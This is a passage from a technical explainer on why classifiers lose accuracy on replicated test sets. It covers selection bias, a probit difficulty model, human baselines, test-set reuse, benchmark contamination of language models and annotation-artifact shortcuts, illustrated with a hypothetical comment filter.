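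$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta).$$

Take $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten votes per image. The weights are then $10/14$ and $4/14$, so 71% of the new set has the intended frequencies and 29% is unfiltered. The average true frequency is 0.60 for the original images and 0.50 for the pool, so it is 0.57 for the new set. The new set's average on the recorded votes would still be 0.60, as intended. The unfiltered share rises to 44% with five votes per image and falls to 9% with 40, but no finite number of votes brings it to zero.

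### Measuring the selection frequencies again

The coin example also suggests the remedy, which is to collect new votes on the same images. Engstrom and colleagues showed workers new grids of 48 images. Each grid contained ten old ImageNet images, ten from the replication, Flickr candidates, and controls from other classes. They used nearly the same interface and collected 40 votes per image. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, each to within 0.1 points. The new set, previously two points ahead, was now 4.5 points behind.

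Both averages were also much higher than in the first experiment. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to better data. They admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work, paid them about twice as much, and let nobody judge the same image twice. The workers could not tell which set an image came from, so these changes are unlikely to have favoured one set.

The bias also appears in the original votes, so the change of workers can't explain it. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the votes for each candidate and held out the rest. The chosen images averaged 0.71 on the votes used to select them and 0.69 on the held-out votes. The drop in accuracy also depended on the number of votes. Classifiers scored 20.8 points lower on the raw Flickr pool than on the original set. Reweighting the pool to match ImageNet's selection frequencies reduced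 the gap to 14.0 points with five votes per image and to 12.2 with ten, and it was still shrinking at ten.

To find out how much of the accuracy drop this explains, the team estimated how the classifiers would score if the new set had the same true selection frequencies as the old one. If $a(q)$ is a classifier's accuracy on new images with true frequency $q$, and $p_1(q)$ is the distribution of $q$ among the old images, the adjusted accuracy is

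$$\int_0^1 a(q)\,p_1(q)\,dq.$$

Using the 40-vote frequencies in place of $q$ cut the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. But even 40 votes contain some noise, so this estimate still has a weaker form of the bias it is meant to remove. The team tried two corrections. The jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with one worker left out at a time and uses the change to extrapolate to an unlimited number of workers, gave a gap of 4.6 points. Fitting smooth curves for $a(q)$ and for the distribution of $q$ in each set, while allowing for the noise in the votes, gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this estimate, the difference in selection frequencies would account for 8.1 of the original 11.7 points.

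### What the 3.6-point estimate assumes

The estimate treats the workers as interchangeable, so that each vote on an image is an independent draw with probability $q$. But some workers tick more boxes than others regardless of the image. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for this would explain more of the gap.

The curve-fitting method also assumes that a blend of three beta distributions fits the frequencies and that a smooth piecewise cubic curve fits the accuracy. The ± 1.5 covers random variation in the data but not a wrong choice of curve. The team got similar results when they changed the number of free parameters. The jackknife does not need these curves, but it assumes that the bias shrinks in proportion to one over the number of votes. Here the bias shrank slightly faster than that at the end, which suggests that 4.6 points is too high. Still, the two methods rest on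 different assumptions, and most of the drop disappears under both.

The calculation leaves out a further bias. The old images passed one filter around 2010 and another in the replication, while the new images passed only the later one. If the 2010 workers used somewhat different standards, the old images meet both sets of standards and the new ones may not. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure this bias.

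The three test sets of Recht and colleagues don't reliably show whether a gap of 4.5 points in average selection frequency is large enough to move accuracy by 8.1 points. Across those sets, accuracy rose by only about 0.7 points for each point of selection frequency, which suggests that the gap is too small, but the votes used to choose the images also overstate their frequencies. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the effect on accuracy depends on the whole distribution of frequencies, which can differ between two sets with similar averages.

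Because the adjustment is a reweighting, it cannot show that low agreement among workers makes images hard for a classifier. Images that fewer workers select may also be cluttered, show an unusual member of the class, or have a wrong label. The estimate indicates that classifiers do worse on images that fewer workers select and that the new set has more of them.

Later papers have cited the estimate more often than they have tested it. Anzaku and colleagues misquote it as 3.6% of the gap, when it is 3.6 percentage points, or about 30% of the gap. They attribute much of the drop to multi-label images instead. The two explanations probably overlap, since a worker looking for a mouse may well pass over a picture dominated by a keyboard. An earlier paper by Anzaku and colleagues describes another study that also found a smaller drop than the original report, after accounting for how uncertain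 the models were about each image.

### A model of difficulty

If the new images are harder, a strong classifier and a weak one should both lose accuracy, but not the same number of points. Recht and colleagues give a simple model that predicts how the two losses relate. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below $z$. The probit transform is the inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a share into the corresponding $z$. The probits of 50%, 80% and 90% are 0, 0.84 and 1.28. The transform stretches the scale near 0%, where accuracy can't fall much further, and near 100%, where it can't rise much further.

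Suppose each example has a difficulty $\tau$, and that difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier with skill $s$ gets an example of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. This is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ falls below $s-\tau$, or equivalently that $Z+\tau$ falls below $s$. Over the whole test set, $Z+\tau$ is the sum of two independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$. The classifier's expected accuracy is therefore

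$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(A) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

The probit of the accuracy is a linear function of skill. A second test set with mean difficulty $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$ gives another linear function of the same skill. Eliminating $s$ from the two equations gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A') = u\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + v, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1+\sigma^2}{1+\sigma'^2}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu-\mu'}{\sqrt{1+\sigma'^2}}.$$

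If we then plot the probits of the classifiers' new scores against those of their old ones, all classifiers lie on one line. If difficulty varies equally in both sets, the slope $u$ is 1 and every classifier drops by the same amount on the probit scale. The slope also bears on whether researchers have overused the old test set.

If the probit shifts by −0.4, a classifier that scored 90% goes from a probit of 1.28 to 0.88, and its accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.88)$, or about 81%. A classifier that scored 80% goes from 0.84 to 0.44, and its accuracy falls to about 67%. The same increase in difficulty lowers the first classifier's accuracy by 9 points and the second's by 13.

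The scores Recht and colleagues published fit this pattern fairly well. The shift in the table below is the probit of the new accuracy minus the probit of the old one. Random features and Fisher vectors are methods from before deep networks became dominant.

| Test set | Classifier | Old | New | Drop in points | Probit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | −0.45 |
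| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | −0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | −0.50 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | −0.36 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | −0.31 |
| ImageNet | Smallest Fisher vector model | 21.2 | 15.0 | 6.2 | −0.24 |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest classifier lost more than five times as many accuracy points as the best one, but the two moved almost equally far on the probit scale. The best classifier's drop was therefore small mostly because it started near 100%, and is weak evidence that it handles harder images better. On ImageNet, the probit shift varies more between classifiers, which is consistent with the model if the new images vary more in difficulty than the old ones.

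Recht and colleagues warn against taking the model as the true explanation. Other assumptions about difficulty also produce straight lines, and a good fit does not show that difficulty is a single quantity. The model is still useful for comparing drops between classifiers with different starting scores.

### Whether people also find the new images harder

Comparing human accuracy on the two test sets helps explain why the new examples are harder for classifiers. If people's accuracy drops as much as the classifiers' does, the new examples may be ambiguous, badly labelled or too blurred to recognise, and the drop is little evidence of a problem specific to classifiers. If people do just as well on the new set, its images contain enough information for a correct answer and the classifiers are failing to use it.

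Recht and colleagues ran a small test of this on CIFAR-10. They took roughly the 5% of images that the fewest classifiers got right, 500 from the original test set and 115 from the new one, and showed them in random order to nine graduate students. Four students did better on the old images and five on the new ones. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images.

This experiment used only 115 new images, so each student's score on them is uncertain by about 8 points either way. It also compares only the most difficult twentieth of each set, so it would miss any excess of moderately hard images in the new set, which could be where a typical network loses its 8 points. A random sample from each set would have been more informative.

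In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five people trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes using a labelling guide they wrote themselves. Over 28 days, they labelled random samples of 1,000 images each from the original validation set and the replication, shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it named any class that reviewers had accepted for the image.

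| | Original | Replication | Drop | Had reviewed the images before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | – |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | – |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | – |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | No |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | No |

The people's scores fell by about half a point on average, and the three networks' by 5 to 8 points. FixRes's score fell even though it had trained on a billion Instagram images in addition to ImageNet.

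Starting closer to 100% does not explain why the people's accuracy held steady. The three networks' accuracy fell by 0.31 to 0.44 on the probit scale. The same shift would have lowered the people's average, which was 95.2% on the original images, by 4 to 6 points.

A more serious weakness is that the participants were the researchers themselves. Three of them had reviewed every image while preparing the answer key, and they may have remembered some even though they then stayed away from the data for six months. The other two had not seen the test images and show the same pattern. All five also took part in the final review of which answers to accept. They could not look up their own answers, and the team mixed in model predictions, but people may still accept the answers that people tend to give. This would raise the human scores in general, but it is less clear why it would hide a drop between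 the two sets.

Even so, the replication images may be slightly harder for people. The trained participants had unlimited time and spent up to 40 minutes on a single image, so they may have needed more effort on the new images and still reached the right answer. The median time was a minute or less for 756 of the old images and 714 of the new ones. This difference of 4.2 ± 3.9 points is barely distinguishable from chance, but it is consistent with the lower selection frequency that Engstrom and colleagues measured among crowd workers. Slow images do not account for the networks' losses, however, because FixRes still fell from 96.2% to 92.3% on the images that people labelled within a minute.

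Shankar and colleagues conclude that their human participants prove a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets. That is a fair reading, and it means the pictures and their labels do not make the networks' drop unavoidable. It is also consistent with the finding that selection explains most of the drop, because the new set can contain more images of a kind that networks often misclassify but people classify well.

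The same control is harder to run for abuse, because the right answer is a human judgement. Annotators' scores measure only how much they agree with other people, so lower scores on the new comments would show that those comments divide opinion more.

### Easy and hard comments

The filter's remaining drop from 93.0% to 84.0% is a shift of −0.48 on the probit scale, about as large as the shifts on the CIFAR-10 replication. A change in difficulty could plausibly cause a drop this large, so the company should measure how the two sets compare in difficulty.

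The company shuffles the 1,000 new comments together with 1,000 of the old ones and asks ten new annotators to label each comment under the old rules. It calls a comment easy if at least nine of the ten give the corrected label, and hard otherwise. The votes must be new for both sets, because votes that helped decide which comments to keep would make those comments look easier than they are. The company also should not define hard comments as those the filter gets wrong, since the filter would then score 0% on them.

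Suppose 70% of the old comments turn out to be easy but only 60% of the new ones, perhaps because the original team discarded some comments that its annotators disagreed about. On the new comments, the filter gets 94% of the easy ones and 69% of the hard ones right:

$$0.60 \times 94 + 0.40 \times 69 = 84.0.$$

Giving the new set the same mix as the old one changes the weights but not the two accuracies:

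$$0.70 \times 94 + 0.30 \times 69 = 86.5.$$

The difference in mix therefore accounts for 2.5 points and leaves the filter 6.5 ± 2.4 points below its 93.0% on the standard test set. The filter evidently does better on the old comments than on new ones that people find equally easy or hard.

The 2.5 points are probably an underestimate, because ten votes sort the comments imperfectly. If 85% of all annotators would agree with a comment's label, the comment still has a 54% chance of getting at least nine votes out of ten and counting as easy. Such mistakes make the two groups more alike, so their accuracies move closer together and reweighting has less effect. Engstrom and colleagues saw the same thing. Their simple 40-vote estimate left a gap of 5.7 points, and their corrected one left 3.6. The company could ask for more votes on comments near the boundary, or fit a model of the noise as Engstrom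 and colleagues did.

The reweighted 86.5% helps explain the drop, but it is not a better forecast than 84.0% of how the filter will perform in use. If users post as many hard comments as the new set contains, the old set contained unrealistically few.

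## Checking for test reuse and leakage

The comment filter scores 93.0% on the standard test set and 86.5% on the new comments after the labels are corrected, the old rules applied and the mix of easy and hard comments matched. The 93.0% may still overstate how well the filter does on fresh comments from the old population. Somebody may have chosen the filter by its score on the 5,000 standard test comments, or its training data may have included some of them.

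### The best of many tries

Suppose a team trains $k$ versions of a classifier that all have the same true accuracy $A$ and make their mistakes independently. On $n$ test examples their scores scatter around $A$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. The highest of $k$ such scores lies at most about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ standard deviations above $A$ on average, so picking the best-scoring version inflates its score by roughly

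$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}\,\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

If 1,000 versions of a classifier all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best score among them on a 10,000-example test set will be too high by about 1.5 points, which is the standard error (0.4 points) times √(2 ln 1,000), or 3.7. (The exact average is nearer 1.3.) With 10,000 versions the estimate rises only to 1.7 points, so choosing among models that were fixed in advance can't explain a 10-point drop on a test set of this size.

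Using test scores to decide what to try next can inflate the final score much more than picking the best of many programs. For example, a team could score 1,000 programs that label 10,000 test comments as abusive or harmless at random, reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50%, and combine all 1,000 by majority vote. After the reversals, each program scores on average about 0.4 points above chance on the test set. The vote adds up these small advantages, so it scores about 60% on the test set but 50% on any other comments. Picking the single best program would gain less than 2 points.

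Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that when models are selected by their test scores and combined by majority vote, the gain in test score grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$, where $k$ is the number of models tested and $n$ is the number of test examples. Hardt and Recht point out that the usual bound for a held-out score guarantees nothing once the number of adaptively chosen models reaches the number of test examples.

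A team can inflate its test score by combining the models that did best on the test set, or by keeping the input variables that correlate with the test labels. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) simulated an analyst who used held-out data to check which variables predicted the label, then scored the finished classifier on the same data and got a score that was too high. Cross-validation and the bootstrap do not fix this, because the analyst would still be using the same examples to choose the variables and test the classifier.

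### The argument from the slope

Researchers had tuned models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built their replication sets, so adaptivity was the obvious suspect for the drops. They argue against it in four steps:

1. Researchers tuned later models on the old test set more than earlier ones, because each generation built on the published scores of the last.
2. More tuning produces a larger adaptivity gap.
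3. If adaptivity caused the drops, later models would therefore lose more on new images, and progress on the old test set would bring diminishing gains on the new one.
4. The gains did not diminish. A straight line fitted to the models' new and old accuracies has a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 on ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19), so each point gained on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one.

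A year earlier, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), by the same team, reported a similar slope of 1.62 with fewer models. The best network's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points on the old images to 8 on the new ones. Cutout, a training technique that hides part of each picture, added 0.12 points to one network's old score and about 1.5 to its new one. If Cutout had merely suited the old test images, it should not have helped more on the new ones.

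One weakness in the argument is that it treats a higher score as a sign of more tuning on the test set, because nobody counted how often researchers had tuned each model on it.

The measured slope of 1.69 is also about what a change in difficulty alone predicts, so 1 is the wrong value to compare it with. Under the difficulty model, harder images shift every classifier equally on the probit scale, which gives a slope above 1 when scores are well above one half. With a shift of −0.45, a classifier that scored 90% on CIFAR-10 falls to 79.7% and one that scored 95% falls to 88.4%. The gap between them grows from 5 points to 8.7, a slope of 1.74 without any adaptivity.

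The same calculation for ImageNet, with a shift of −0.35 and scores between 70% and 80%, gives a slope of about 1.19. The measured slope is a little lower, at 1.11, which could mean that later models had adapted slightly more to the original test set or that the new images varied more in difficulty. If adaptation caused the whole difference, the extra tuning of later models would still explain only about 1.5 of the 10.7 points the best network lost. That network shifted by −0.36 and AlexNet, from 2012, by −0.31. With AlexNet's shift, the best network would have scored about 73.7% instead of 72.2%.

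Recht and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in the argument. Adaptivity might lower every model's score by roughly the same amount, in which case the slope would not show it. They say that testing for this would require new examples drawn from exactly the same population as the old test set, which a separate collection effort cannot guarantee.

### Kaggle's hidden test sets

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public score throughout the competition and can adapt to it, while their private score stays hidden until the end. Because the split is random, there is no distribution gap between the parts, so the public score minus the private one directly estimates the adaptivity gap.

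An early paper on the theory of data reuse, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points of zero, and was positive about as often as negative.

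Five competitions had larger differences, and all five had defects that could explain them. One had a split that was not random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part of the test set had 90 to 209 examples.

Adaptation should be worst among the best submissions, so the team also looked at the top 10% in the four largest accuracy competitions. In one, run by the insurer Allstate, public scores were about a point too high. The strongest evidence against adaptation comes from a speech-recognition competition with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples. For accuracies around 85%, the best-of-$k$ formula allows a gain of nearly 3 points there, yet the top submissions did slightly better on the private examples. The largest competition, with 35,247 submissions, is a weaker test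 because it had almost 250,000 public examples, enough to keep that gain below half a point for any submissions chosen in advance.

Small differences between public and private scores were still more common than random splitting alone would explain, especially among the top submissions. So some adaptation probably occurred, but it rarely made a difference of more than a point. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against it.

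### Reuse of the SQuAD test set

Kaggle competitions are short compared with the years researchers spend on a popular benchmark. The replication of SQuAD by Miller and colleagues covers a longer period and a different kind of data. For 95% of systems, the new scores were within 2.7 points of the originals.

SQuAD also has a development set, published with its answers, which researchers used heavily to choose their systems. The original test set stayed hidden. If reusing the development set had inflated its scores much, they would be higher than the hidden test scores, but the two match closely for all but three systems.

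Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of adaptive overfitting, but their plot is consistent with a small effect. The slope on the new Wikipedia questions is 0.92, so stronger systems lost slightly more, as we would expect if there were some adaptive overfitting. XLNet, for example, lost 2.8 points, while the average system lost 1.5. This extra loss of about a point is close to the size of the effects on Kaggle.

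### Why heavy reuse does so little harm

Test reuse does less harm when models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 62%. When two models mostly fail on the same images, a lucky draw of test images raises both scores, so luck has less influence on which model scores higher.

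The best-of-$k$ formula can account for similarity between versions if we replace $A(1-A)$ with $d/2$, where $d$ is the share of examples that exactly one of two versions gets right. For ImageNet models, lowering $d$ from the 38% expected under independence to the actual 15% cuts the gain by more than a third.

Mania and colleagues derive a guarantee for models chosen before anyone sees their scores. On ImageNet's 50,000 images, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 such models before the risk that any score is off by more than a percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for similarity between the models raises this number about fourfold. The researchers also found high similarity between models in an automatic search for network designs, where each result guides the next choice.

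Having many classes probably also reduces overfitting from test set reuse, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). That protects ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but not a two-class filter. Researchers also often pay attention to a score only if it beats the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the test set from each attempt.

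These protections are weaker when data are scarce. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for training settings and found no harm from tuning too long in about 60% of them. The other searches ended with worse settings than ones they had already found. Repeated cross-validation reduced the problem considerably compared with a single held-out set.

They also fail if the test set differs systematically from the training data, because tuning can then pick up the difference. In *What Does LOL Measure?*, Srinivasan (2026) trained a network to brighten dark photographs and saved a copy at regular intervals. Choosing the copy by its test score instead of its score on held-back training images added 0.08 to 0.16 decibels on one benchmark. Decibels here measure how closely the output matches the target picture. The gain was 0.9 to 2.0 decibels on another benchmark,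 whose test pictures were 14% darker than its training pictures. On that benchmark, the test score favoured a copy from early in training that still produced dark pictures. The experiment used one network and five runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Finding copies of test examples

If a share $d$ of the test examples have copies in the training data, and the classifier scores $A_c$ on those and $A_r$ on the rest, leakage adds at most about

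$$d\,(A_c - A_r)$$

to the score. It matters most for classifiers that are otherwise mediocre. If 5% of CIFAR-10's test images had copies in the training set, a network with 93% accuracy on the others could gain no more than 0.35 points, which is little beside its 8-point drop.

A program can easily find exact copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from the content of each example, because identical examples get identical codes. Srinivasan did this with the decoded pixels of two photo-brightening benchmarks and found that 91 of the 100 target pictures in one test set were also in the other benchmark's training set. This method misses a copy if even one pixel or character has changed.

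To find near copies, a program can measure the distance between each test example and every training example and show people the closest matches. For their CIFAR-10 replication, Recht and colleagues compared images pixel by pixel and reviewed the ten nearest neighbours of every new image by hand. Pixel distance works poorly for cropped or mirrored images.

The usual method for text is to look for long runs of words that two examples share. Another method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. This can catch a reworded copy, but it also flags texts that only share a topic, so people need to check a sample of the matches to decide how similar two texts must be to count as copies.

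A random split can put near copies of the same example in both the training set and the test set. If users paste the same insult under fifty articles, for instance, it will end up in both. RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned tobacco documents, also has duplicates across its training and test sets. Grouping the copies before splitting, and assigning each whole group to one set, prevents this.

### Freshly written tests for language models

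Developers train large language models on text gathered from across the internet, which includes many published test sets. Outsiders usually cannot search that text because developers keep it private, but they can write new questions and compare a model's scores on the old and new ones.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a new test set modelled on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Their annotators saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with a given number of solution steps. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After a further review, they matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

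"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports three checks on whether its new problems were harder than those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 from GSM8K. Two language models trained on text older than GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

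The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. A score of 75% on 1,205 problems is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way, so a small drop for one model could be chance, but some families, such as Microsoft's Phi and the smaller Mistral models, lost points at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more, though this explained only about a third of the variation. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues think these models may also have seen the old problems but reason well enough to solve new ones.

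Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A search for overlapping text flagged 13.8% of 513 questions as contaminated. When the researchers rewrote 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, six models lost 7.0 points on average, and 19.8 in law and ethics. However, indirect wording may be harder to understand, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models had memorised the questions. The figures for single subjects, such as the 66.7% of philosophy questions that the search flagged, are also unreliable, because 513 questions over 57 subjects is only nine each.

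*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) provides the clearest evidence of leakage. The team tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to produce the next questions in the test set. The team counted a question as leaked only if the output contained its full text, any answer options and the recorded answer, and the input did not.

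By this strict rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which Baidu had released that month, reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, in one case with a spelling mistake from the original. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K. A low figure doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen a test, since the method finds only what the model happens to write out. The figures can also overstate leakage. All four models "leaked" 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, whose sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model can guess one from the other.

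To correct the scores, Qin and colleagues count every leaked question as wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last. The other three lose 1.3 to 5.0 points. But this assumes that the model could not have solved any of the leaked questions by itself. The alternative is to drop them and score only the rest, which the published figures allow:

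| Test set | Leaked | Original score | Leaked questions counted as wrong | Leaked questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (6 problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |

The last column probably overstates ERNIE's ability, because ERNIE may have memorised questions that it did not write out. Its real ability lies somewhere between the last two columns, but so many questions leaked that this range is too wide to be useful. A more precise estimate would require new questions.

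Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its test examples. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Tuning to the original tasks could explain the drops, but the modified tasks may also be harder. The experiment did not use human solvers to compare difficulty, as GSM1k did.

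### Reuse and leakage in the comment filter

Suppose the company's records show that it scored fifty versions of the filter on the standard test set and kept the best. With 5,000 comments and 94% accuracy, the formula gives a gain of at most about 0.9 points if the versions' mistakes were independent. If one version is right and the other wrong on only 3% of the comments for any two versions, the maximum gain falls to 0.5 points. Both figures assume that the developers did not use the scores to guide later versions. A better check is to score the filter on unused comments from the original collection. If none are left, the company can leave the gap uncorrected, since half a point is small next to the margin of error.

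Leakage turns out to matter more. A search finds that 1,000 of the 5,000 standard test comments, or 20%, have near copies in the training set, and the filter gets 99% of these right. Its accuracy on the other 4,000 is therefore

$$\frac{93.0 - 0.20 \times 99}{0.80} = 91.5.$$

The same search finds no copies among the new comments, so the score on them stays at 86.5%, and the gap shrinks from 6.5 to 5.0 ± 2.5 points.

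Removing the copied comments from the test set may correct too much. Comments that people paste repeatedly may be crude insults that the filter would have caught anyway, which would make the remaining 4,000 harder than the full set. The company can check this by instead removing the copies from the training set, retraining the filter, and scoring it on all 5,000 comments. If it scored 92.5%, for example, leakage would account for only half a point.

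If the company built its filter on a public language model, it should also find out whether that model was trained on the test comments. Baidu, for instance, offers *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) as a common starting point for further training, and a classifier built on such a model may retain any test sets that model has memorised. Searching the company's own training comments would not reveal this.

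## Testing whether the classifier relied on shortcuts

After these corrections, the comment filter scores 91.5% on the standard test set and 86.5% on the new comments. The remaining 5.0-point gap may come from the filter's use of a shortcut. A held-out test set cannot reveal the shortcut because it predicts the label there too.

### How annotators leave clues in a dataset

The best-documented shortcuts come from sentence-pair inference, where a classifier decides whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For SNLI and its successor MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

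Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. The right answer depends on the premise, so this classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common class. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, while always guessing the most common class scores 34.3% and 35.4%.

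The workers had fallen into habits. To contradict a premise, they often added a word like "nobody" or "never". To write a neutral hypothesis, they added an adjective or a reason, and to write an entailed one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have taught them some of this. The sample premise in SNLI's guidelines describes two dogs running through a field, and its entailed hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the five words most typical of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues found such words by computing, for each word and class,

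$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})},$$

the pointwise mutual information. It is zero if a word is equally common in all classes, and positive if the word makes the class more likely.

The problem is the mix of examples, which contains too few contradictions without a negation and too few examples that have a negation but are not contradictions. Checking the labels for errors would not reveal this, because all of them can be correct.

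To test whether stronger systems used the same clues as the hypothesis-only classifier, the team split the MNLI test set into examples that classifier got right ("Easy") and the rest ("Hard"). The best of three systems scored 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard. Wrong labels may explain part of this gap. Hard contains only examples the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so it probably has a higher rate of wrong labels than the full test set. That rate can be at most about twice as high, because Hard makes up 46% of the test set.

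Deleting the Easy examples from the training data does not solve the problem either. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word in the other two classes, and it becomes a clue for them.

Similar clues turn up in other tasks. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes a fact-checking dataset on which classifiers that see only the claim are competitive with those that also see the evidence. Identification codes on scanned documents can also reveal the class. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that having language models write the examples does not remove such clues. Hypothesis-only classifiers did well on the machine-written pairs too, and a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones.

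### HANS, a test set for a suspected shortcut

Another approach is to guess what the shortcut is and build a test set on which it fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with HANS. They suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI had learned to assume entailment in three situations:

- Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This fails if the hypothesis swaps subject and object.
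- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This fails for "The baker near the nurse sang" and "The nurse sang".
- The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails for "If the nurse sang, the baker left" and "The nurse sang".

Training on MNLI encourages a classifier to learn these rules. The training set has 2,158 examples that fit the first rule and only 261 that break it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a classifier can handle that half with a second shortcut and still use the first rule.

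HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Half of them agree with the rules and half break them. To rule out unfamiliar grammar as the cause of a failure, the team used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test needs.

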